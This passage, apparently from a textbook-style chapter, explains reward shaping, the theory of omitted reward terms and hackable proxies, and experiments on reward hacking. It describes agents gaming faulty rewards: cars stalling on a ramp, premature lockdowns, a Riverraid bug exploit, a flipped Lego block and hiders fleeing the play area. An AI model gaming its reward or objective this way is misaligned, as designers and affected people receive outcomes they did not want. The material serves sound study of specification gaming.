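Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the remaining distance to the goal. The shaping term for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

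$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With no discount, the reward for moving to a state with a higher potential equals the penalty for moving back. In Klassen's row of states, a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

The general proof adds up the shaping terms over an episode of $T$ steps. Written out, the discounted sum begins

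$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's choices can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of its starting state. If every terminal state has potential 0, the other term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, is 0. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma < 1$ and the potentials are bounded. Klassen notes that the result also covers near-optimal policies, because shaping does not change how far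 any policy falls short of the best.

It is easy to break the condition on terminal states by accident. In the example with the goal 20 steps away, suppose the quitting exit lies 2 steps in the opposite direction, and the designer sets each state's potential to minus its distance from the goal. The start has a potential of −20 and the goal has 0, as required. The same rule gives the quitting exit −22, but its potential must also be 0 because it is terminal. With both exits at 0, shaping adds 20 to either choice and the break-even step cost stays at 0.83. If the designer leaves the quitting exit at −22, shaping adds 20 for finishing and subtracts 2 for quitting, which raises the break-even step cost to 37/18, or about 2.06. When an episode ends at a time limit, the potential of its final state must also be set to 0.

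The terminal condition also explains when a step cost is harmless. If every non-terminal state has the same potential $K$, shaping adds $\gamma K - K$ to the reward on each non-final step, a constant cost of $c = (1-\gamma)K$. The final step moves to a potential of 0, so its cost is $K$, or $c/(1-\gamma)$. A constant step cost therefore leaves the ranking unchanged if the penalty on the final step equals the discounted sum of the step costs the agent would have incurred by continuing forever. With a step cost of 0.04 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the final penalty is 4. Designers who use step costs usually want shorter episodes, so they leave this penalty out.

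*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular environment. For instance, changing the step reward in the grid from −0.04 to −0.044 does not change the best move from any square. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

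Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for improving $\Phi$. Giving the agent the value of $\Phi$ itself at each step is a different method, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct reward shaping. Under direct reward shaping, a delivery robot that receives 1 for every step it spends within a metre of the door can collect 100 by standing there for 100 steps. Under potential-based shaping with no discount, it would receive 1 when it arrived and nothing for staying.

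### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the agent can expect from that state. With this potential, the best achievable return in the shaped task would be 0 from every state, and the agent could identify a good action from its immediate reward, without learning the long-term consequences. Designers use estimates of these returns, because finding the exact values amounts to solving the task.

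Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a penalty of 1 per step. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues assumed that each attempted move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they estimated the return from any square as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They tried this estimate, and also half of it, as the shaping potential.

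In another grid, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. The state includes which flags have already been picked up, so the agent can't keep earning the increase by returning to the same flag, the way the boat did with its targets.

Many algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without it but receives the shaping rewards. The two agents also behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable. A poor guess can presumably slow learning, even though the best policy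 stays the same.

### Faults that shaping cannot repair

Since shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any mistake in that ranking. At a step cost of 1 in the earlier example, quitting returns −7 and finishing returns −10. A potential based on distance, with both exits at 0, raises these returns to 13 and 10. The shaping term rewards each step towards the goal, but quitting is still the better policy. Only a lower step cost or different rewards at the exits would make finishing better.

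Shaping that adds the same amount to every return also doesn't make up for an omitted term. Without a collision penalty, the best of the three delivery policies in the first section is the one that doesn't slow for people, and it is still the best if shaping adds 100 to every return.

Lowering the potential of states in which the robot is close to a person can't replace the missing penalty. The robot would lose reward as it approached someone and, without discounting, recover all of it as it moved away. The loss would last until the end of the episode if the state included a count of collisions and the potential fell by 20 with each one. But the robot would still recover the full amount on its final step, which takes it to a terminal state with a potential of 0. An ordinary penalty of 20 per collision can change the best policy because the robot never recovers the lost reward.

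CoastRunners shows a limit of potential-based shaping. Krakovna and colleagues describe the game's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. But according to OpenAI, those points made up the score itself, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course. Converting them to a potential-based term would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon, but the designers would still have had to add a reward for finishing the race.

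## Why an omitted term is driven to an extreme

When a reward omits a quantity, the agent has no reason to protect or damage it, so what happens to it depends on how it relates to the remaining terms. The agent sacrifices it only if doing so earns more reward. Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts only progress and energy, but its designer also cares about the building's temperature, fragile parcels and collisions. The temperature stays the same because the robot can't affect it. Fragile parcels do well because the robot drives smoothly to save energy, which also shakes them less. But collisions increase because slowing down for people uses a little more energy.

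Once such an exchange increases the reward, the agent may have no reason to stop partway. In the earlier driving example, the best speed under a penalty weight $L$ was $1/L$, which is 10 at a weight of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. Without the penalty there is no best speed, and the robot drives as fast as its motor allows.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that if a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

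Russell wrote that omitted variables are "often" driven to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, questions how general this is. It accepts that the claim is likely true when the agent pushes the rewarded variables to values that would not normally occur, but notes that it might not hold when those variables only need to reach plausible values. A robot that earns a fixed reward for arriving within ten minutes has no reason to drive faster once it is certain to arrive in time. If delays are unpredictable, however, driving a little faster always makes a late arrival a little less likely, so the robot again has a reason to push omitted terms such as speed towards extremes.

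### A model with a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this pressure must end badly. Their model describes the world by a list of $n$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, all of which the designer would like to be higher. They resemble the term totals of the first section, with penalties turned round so that more is better. The model has four parts:

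- The designer's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute.
- A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on the same limited resources.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The agent's proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.

The agent starts from some initial state and gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. If the proxy has no maximum, the agent keeps raising it forever.

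By Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose one of them ended above its bound. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the proxy, which includes the rewarded attribute but not the omitted one. The supposed final state therefore didn't maximize the proxy.

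This proof depends on the agent being able to exchange any attribute for any other, not on the size of the gain. The exchange is possible because all the attributes share one constraint. The model therefore excludes quantities that the robot can't trade for anything, like the building's temperature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not be bad, since an attribute's lower bound may be tolerable.

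### When the loss has no limit

Suppose a household has 5 units of money in each of two bank accounts. Each unit it holds is worth 1 to the household, and each unit of overdraft costs it 2. An agent moves money between the accounts, and its reward equals the balance of the first account.

If the bank allows no overdraft, the agent ends with balances of 10 and 0. The second account is at its lower bound, as Theorem 1 requires, but the household's utility is still 10. With an overdraft limit of 20, the balances end at 30 and −20, for a utility of 30 − 40 = −10. With a limit of 100, utility falls to −90. The household's loss therefore depends on how far the omitted balance can fall.

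It also depends on the overdraft fee. If the fee were only 1 per unit of overdraft, the household's utility would stay at 10 after every transfer, however large the overdraft became.

Theorem 2 generalises both conditions. It gives the condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the possible states with a utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. A large enough change in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The accounts meet this condition when an overdraft unit costs 2, because a large transfer either way loses money, but not when it costs 1, because the agent can go on transferring money without making the household worse off.

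When the condition holds, neither a better choice of rewarded attributes nor a different optimisation algorithm helps. If it fails, an agent can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while the true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

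$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}.$$

They prove that Theorem 2's condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. The proof also assumes that $U$ and $C$ are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the rate at which $C$ rises with any attribute never gets close to zero. The agent then keeps increasing something the designer hardly values any longer by giving up things the designer values more and more.

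### Four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

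Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below 0. The agent raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the two omitted ones together.

| State | Proxy | True utility | Omitted units lost per rewarded unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
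| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | No further gain possible |

At first the exchange favours the designer, who gains seven units of revenue and engagement for each unit of diversity and well-being given up. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the rate is one for one and utility is at its maximum. The agent continues past this point because the proxy is still rising. The proxy's final gain of 0.14 uses up the last 2 units of the omitted attributes.

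The damage is limited in this example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of Theorem 2. A negative amount of an attribute has a positive square, so going below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The agent would therefore stop at 0 even without a lower bound. Losses can grow without limit only if cutting an attribute always frees something the agent can use.

Whether the omission harms the designer also depends on the starting point and on how many attributes the proxy omits. Starting from (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is 10, optimising the same incomplete proxy raises utility to 14.1. If the proxy includes three of the attributes, the agent ends with 5.77 of each of those three, and utility is 17.3, higher than the 16 at (1, 1, 7, 7).

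### What a small weight buys

Now suppose that the designer finds a way to measure diversity and well-being and adds them to the proxy with a weight of $w$, while revenue and engagement keep a weight of 1. If the agent ends with $x$ of each of the first two attributes and $y$ of each of the others, it maximises $2x + 2wy$ subject to $x^2 + y^2 = 50$. The solution has $y = wx$, so the true utility is

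$$2(x+y) = 2(1+w)\sqrt{\frac{50}{1+w^2}}.$$

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |

A weight of 0.1 is only a tenth of the correct value, yet it recovers almost a quarter of the utility lost by omitting the terms. A weight of 0.5 recovers more than four fifths. Any weight between 1/7 and 7 leaves the designer better off than at the start, so the designer's guess can be wrong by a factor of almost seven in either direction.

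Small weights work here because the first units of a neglected attribute use hardly any of the limit on the sum of squares. Raising diversity from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, whereas raising revenue from 6 to 7 adds 13.

The result is very different if the attributes always trade off one for one, as they do when their sum, rather than the sum of their squares, is limited to 16. At any weight below 1, the agent puts everything into revenue and engagement and might end at (8, 8, 0, 0), so a weight of 0.9 produces no more diversity than a weight of 0. At exactly 1, every way of dividing the 16 units gives the same reward, and above 1 the agent switches entirely to diversity and well-being. The choice between a few fixed policies has the same kind of jump at a break-even weight.

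The designer in this example loses nothing from this neglect, because all the attributes are worth the same and the total stays at 16. But if diversity and well-being were worth 3 per unit, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (8, 8, 0, 0) would cut true utility from 44 to 16, and a weight of 0.9 would not prevent this.

### Holding attributes fixed and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. One is to stop the agent from altering the omitted attributes. The designer can then use the true utility function, with those attributes fixed at their initial values, as the proxy, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. An agent restricted in this way moves from (1, 1, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 5) and raises utility from 12 to 20.

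Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the same agent cannot improve anything. The two sevens use 98 of the 100 units available, and the other 2 are already divided between revenue and engagement in the best way. The restriction prevents harmful exchanges, but it also rules out the beneficial ones that the unrestricted agent made first. It is also hard to apply, because the agent has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed. Penalties on side effects approximate the restriction by discouraging changes to the world in general.

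The other remedy is for the designer to monitor the state and replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This isn't enough by itself, because the agent might give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designer can react. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off immediately, which also rules out any gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it doesn't change an attribute more than the gain in the proxy requires. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and all the omitted ones are strictly less sensitive, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. In the example, an attribute with value $s_i$ has sensitivity $1/(2s_i)$, which at the start is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two. The designer should reward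 revenue and engagement at first, then switch the agent off at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. If the agent gets beyond (7, 7, 1, 1) before the next check, the designer ends up worse off than at the start. The method therefore requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond.

Updating can also stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can hold only two attributes and the state is (3, 3, 3, 8.54), with a utility of 17.5. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so any pair leaves out at least one of them, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

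Combining both remedies does reach the best state, given further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$. At each update, the designer rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent could first balance revenue against diversity, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7) with a utility of 18. It could then balance engagement against well-being to reach (5, 5, 5, 5).

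To choose these pairs, the designer has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those outside the proxy. The method suits attributes that a designer can judge from the results but can't easily put into code, and it helps less with attributes that nobody has thought of.

### Proxies that cannot be exploited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results assume that attributes compete for resources. Skalse and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked when a proxy is safe in any finite task. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies in the set the agent can choose from. A tie under only one of the two rewards doesn't count as a reversal.

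Policies A, B and C from the second section earn 10, 8 and 5 and cause 4, 1 and 0 units of damage. Suppose the designer's true penalty weight is 0.5, but the proxy omits damage. The proxy returns then equal the earnings, and the true returns are 8, 7.5 and 5. Both rewards rank A first, B second and C third, so an agent that can choose only among these three can't exploit the proxy.

Now suppose the agent picks A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3 before each episode. This mixture has a proxy return of 8.5, above B's 8, but a true return of 7.1, below B's 7.5, so omitting the term has reversed the ranking of the mixture and B.

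The reversal occurs because the return of a mixture is the average of the returns of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If we rescale both rewards so that A scores 1 and C scores 0, B scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.83 on the true reward. A mixture that picks A with probability $p$ and C otherwise scores $p$ on both, so any $p$ between 0.6 and 0.83 makes it better than B on the proxy and worse on the true reward. The same method produces a reversal for any policy whose two rescaled scores differ, so ruling out reversals requires every policy to have the same rescaled score on both rewards. The two rankings must therefore be identical unless one of them ranks all policies equally.

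An agent whose choices depend only on its current state can't always copy such a mixture. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" ends up at one end, while an agent that flips at every step wanders. Skalse and colleagues prove by a longer argument that the result still holds for agents that depend only on their current state. It also holds if the set contains only policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets still allow small variations in every direction, some of which produce a reversal.

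If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from it and doesn't rank them all equal. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so the first reward with a new tie is unhackable with respect to the original.

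In the example, as the penalty weight rises from 0, the first tie is between A and B, at a break-even weight of 2/3. A designer whose true weight is 2/3 can safely omit damage, because A and B give the designer equal utility. At any higher true weight, the designer prefers B to A, and omitting damage reverses that ranking. For this set of policies, omitting the term is safe if and only if its true weight is no higher than the first break-even weight.

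A proxy might also be a simplification of the true reward, meaning it turns some strict preferences into ties but adds no new distinctions. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of two or more policies has a useful simplification if no two of them tie under the true reward. When there are ties, a simplification may not exist, because it has to preserve all the ties at once.

These exceptions cover all deterministic policies in a finite task, but there may be many such policies. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024. With so many pairs to compare, a designer can't easily know whether an omitted term's weight is below the smallest value that would cause a reversal.

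### Limited optimisation and correlated proxies

One objection to both sets of results is that real agents rarely find the best policy. In the four-attribute example, stopping short of the best policy would protect the designer almost completely. An agent that stopped at 90% of the proxy's maximum would leave utility at 18.9, close to the best possible value. Utility falls below its starting value only after the proxy passes 99% of its maximum, at (7, 7, 1, 1).

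The safe range can be much smaller. In the bank example with an overdraft limit of 20, the proxy can reach at most 30, but utility starts to fall once the first account passes 10, a third of the way to that maximum. A designer who watches only the proxy can't tell where that point is, because the proxy rises steadily on both sides of it.

Better training can also lead an agent, without warning, to find a loophole it had previously missed. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. They argue that designers shouldn't rely on an agent failing to find a loophole, because nobody can predict when such improvements will come.

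Skalse and colleagues accept, however, that some reversals hardly matter. A robot learning to wash dishes could, in principle, solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the designer's true reward. That possibility makes the proxy hackable but doesn't endanger anyone. They suggest weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them, or ignoring those that make little difference to the true reward. They add that it will take extensive experiments to find out when hackable proxies lead to actual hacking. Pan and colleagues observed hacking in five of the nine settings they tested.

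Even when a proxy correlates with the designer's goal, maximising it can give a worse result than the average random choice. In the four-attribute example, the proxy of revenue plus engagement has a correlation of about 0.27 with true utility across states drawn uniformly by area from all those that use the whole limit. These states have an average utility of 17.0, but the agent that maximises the proxy ends at 14.1.

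The correlation describes typical states, but maximising the proxy leads to a very unusual one in which both omitted attributes are 0. A higher correlation can help. Giving diversity and well-being a weight of 0.5 raises the correlation to about 0.64, and the agent then ends with a utility of 19.0. But no correlation measured on ordinary states guarantees a good result at the maximum, so the designer also needs to know what the agent can give up to reach it.

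### Weaker incentives for what can be measured

Economists encountered this problem earlier in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare omitted reward terms to gaps in contracts, which arise because nobody foresaw a situation, because writing a clause for it was too expensive, or because no court could verify what happened. They conclude that gaps in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete reward works best.

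In 1991, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Weaker incentives may therefore be better. In their example, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it, paying a teacher according to students' test scores encourages the teacher to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Other economists gave the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need.

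Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the advice to a self-driving car. A designer can easily measure speed and crashes but has only unreliable measures of whether the car cooperates with other drivers. The designer may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be ideal so that the weaker signal about cooperation has its full effect. They add that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because other important outcomes can't be rewarded.

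The four-attribute example shows why this can work. Suppose diversity and well-being have a weight of only 0.1 because their measurements are poor. Lowering the weights on revenue and engagement from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising the other two weights to 0.5, and utility rises from 15.5 to 19.0. If the designer can't measure diversity and well-being at all, rewarding nothing is better than rewarding revenue and engagement. Rewarding nothing leaves the system at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, while rewarding revenue and engagement eventually lowers utility to 14.1.

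The advice to weaken incentives doesn't carry over fully from people to reinforcement-learning agents. A teacher on a fixed salary may still want students to learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a person hired to carry boxes would walk round a vase even if the contract didn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. An agent trained only on the reward has no such motives. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, cutting both weights by 80% leaves their ratio unchanged, and the best policy still drives diversity and well-being to 0. Weaker incentives help only if something else, such as another reward term or a limit on training, leads the agent to preserve what the designer can't measure.

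Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest adding broad measures of success that respond to many omitted quantities. In economics, an owner can sometimes solve an incentive problem by selling the firm to the worker, who then gains or loses from everything that affects its profits. Similarly, a designer could reward a photo-tagging system partly for the size of the social network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. They argue that when Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the offence probably hurt the company on all such measures, even though nobody had written a penalty for that mistake. Measures this broad also depend on many things other than photo tags, so an agent may need a lot of experience to learn which of its choices affected them.

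## What happened when terms were missing or underweighted

The theorems on omission describe the best policy for an incomplete reward, but training may never produce that policy. To see what training does produce, Pan and colleagues (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated tasks, trained agents of different strengths on them, and scored the agents with the true reward. The agents were tiny by current standards, but the study is still useful because it tested wrong weights and missing terms side by side. The newer tests of language models described below instead measure how often a finished model exploits a flawed score.

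### Four simulated tasks

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car in front. One version has an on-ramp where cars join a highway. The other has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration.

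In the epidemic task, the agent manages an outbreak of COVID-19 in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and it tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions, which have five stages. The true reward balances health, economic and political consequences.

The other two tasks are playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies, and treating a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the diabetes task, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes based on the past four hours of glucose readings and doses.

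Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies by three faults: misweighting, using the wrong quantity, and too narrow a scope. They have no separate category for omission, and they class the proxy that ignores political cost as using the wrong quantity, although it is the clearest omission.

They wanted to know whether stronger agents do more harm with the same faulty reward, and they varied an agent's strength in four ways:

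- Model size: they changed the width and depth of the neural networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.
- Training time: they trained Riverraid agents for more steps.
- Precision of actions: they rounded each acceleration in the traffic task to a multiple of a fixed amount, then made that amount smaller.
- Quality of observations: they tested more of the population at random in the epidemic task.

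More precise control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the epidemic also lowered the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed both declines.

### Results for the nine proxies

Pan and colleagues tested all nine proxies with models of different sizes. In the table, "true reward fell" means that the true reward dropped as the models grew, and "sudden change" means that behaviour switched at a certain model size and the true reward fell sharply.

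| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too weak | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too weak | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |
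| Epidemic | Penalty on health damage too weak | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting added | Wrong quantity | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces financial cost | Wrong quantity | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it fell suddenly. Only one of the four misweightings, the weak penalty on lane changes, lowered the true reward. Four of the other five proxies lowered it, three of them suddenly, including the one that ignored political cost. This pattern fits the four-attribute example in the previous section, where even a tenth of the correct weight prevented part of the loss.

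Omitting a term from the reward can be harmless, as it was in an experiment with the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward for keeping the plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger models fired less often, but they steered better and survived much longer, so their score still rose through the points they earned by passing checkpoints. Some agents also earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

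In the diabetes task, the proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected bill, on the reasoning that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest treatment. Larger models lowered the risk further but used more insulin. The study priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment cost more overall, so they must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they avoided. A patient with good insurance might still prefer that treatment, so whether this proxy counts as a failure depends on whose preferences define the true reward.

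### The car that does not merge

Average velocity seems a reasonable proxy for commute time, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Agents with small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to slow down. This raised average velocity, but it also raised average commute time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

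A hypothetical example shows how average velocity can improve while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 19 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 23 metres per second and take about 43 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average velocity, counting the stopped car as zero, rises from 23 to 23.75 metres per second. But if the car waits ten minutes before driving the same kilometre, the average journey rises from 43 seconds to 70. The average commute keeps growing the longer the car waits, while the average velocity drops no further once the car has stopped.

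The smaller models showed no sign of this behaviour. Their true reward was acceptable, but at a certain size the agent switched to a different kind of policy. Pan and colleagues conclude that engineers can't rely on extrapolating trends from smaller models to catch such failures.

### Restrictions before anyone is visibly ill

In the epidemic task, the proxy added up infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. The larger model tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger model did better on both quantities in the proxy.

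The proxy reward counts a day of strict rules the same whether hospitals are full or empty, so it doesn't account for the political effect of timing. According to Pan and colleagues, strict rules may provoke unrest when there are no clear signs of infection. The larger model imposed its strictest rules when few people were in intensive care, which improved both rewarded terms but worsened the omitted political one. A smaller model that reacted late did less political damage, but only because it was worse at controlling the epidemic.

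### Gaming despite a positive correlation

Pan and colleagues tested whether such failures happen only when the proxy is a poor measure of the goal. They took two versions of an agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from when its proxy reward was highest, ran 30 episodes with each, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the episodes.

In most cases the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even when the agent later exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower for the fully trained version of the agent than for the early one, but still high. Across the four environments, the only negative correlation was on the merging road when velocity replaced commute time in the reward. That pair of rewards also showed the worst gaming, while pairs with a very high correlation showed none, so the correlation is of some use in predicting gaming.

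The correlation may mislead because all 30 episodes come from the same policy. They differ mostly by chance, and light traffic raises both rewards. Gaming depends on what happens when the agent changes its policy, which episodes from a single policy can't show.

### Harm from misweighted proxies

Two other parts of the same study suggest that misweighting does more harm than the table indicates. One is the experiment on training time, where the true reward was for keeping the Riverraid plane alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalised rough movement too weakly. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. This appears to be the same misweighting that the table marks as harmless. If so, longer training caused harm that larger networks did not.

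The other is a benchmark for detecting bad policies without access to the true reward. One author labelled policies of different sizes as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark left out ambiguous cases. Among policies trained on misweighted proxies, 7 of 10 on the merging road and 9 of 12 at the bottleneck were labelled problematic. The shares were lower for the benchmark's other three proxies, at 9 of 16, 7 of 23 and 6 of 13.

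Lane changes matter most where lanes narrow, so the bottleneck proxy is presumably the one that penalises lane changes too weakly. The merging-road proxy would then be the one with the weak penalty on acceleration, which the table marks as harmless. However, the labels are relative, so a policy can count as problematic because others did better, even if its true reward did not fall as the models grew. The shares therefore can't show that misweighting is worse than other faults, but they do show that policies trained on wrong weights varied widely in true reward.

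The detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but none was reliable in every environment. One detector gave a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in the bottleneck environment but only 45% in the epidemic, which is worse than guessing.

### How far nine cases can go

The nine examples show that a faulty reward can cause harm suddenly, even when it correlates positively with the true reward, and that some faulty rewards cause no visible harm. They can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs in practice, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the mistakes engineers usually make.

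The table is also weak evidence that omitting a term is worse than misweighting it. If the five bad results were spread at random over the nine rows, there would be about a one in six chance of at most one falling on the four misweightings. Several rows also share a simulator, so they are not independent. The result of each misweighting also depends on how wrong the weight is. A lower weight on acceleration, for example, might cross a break-even point and change the result. The theory gives a better reason than the table to treat missing terms as the greater danger.

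### Recorded cases, sorted by fault

Outside controlled experiments, most of the evidence is anecdotal. The flipped Lego block is a case of missing terms, because the reward measured only the height of the red block's bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues name two criteria the designers left out: the top face should be above the bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. With those terms, flipping the block would no longer earn the full reward.

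A penalty was also missing in a game of hide-and-seek for three to six agents, with movable boxes and ramps. Pan and colleagues recount Baker and colleagues' finding that, without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away endlessly, which kept them out of the seekers' sight. The missing penalty was easy to identify once someone had seen this behaviour.

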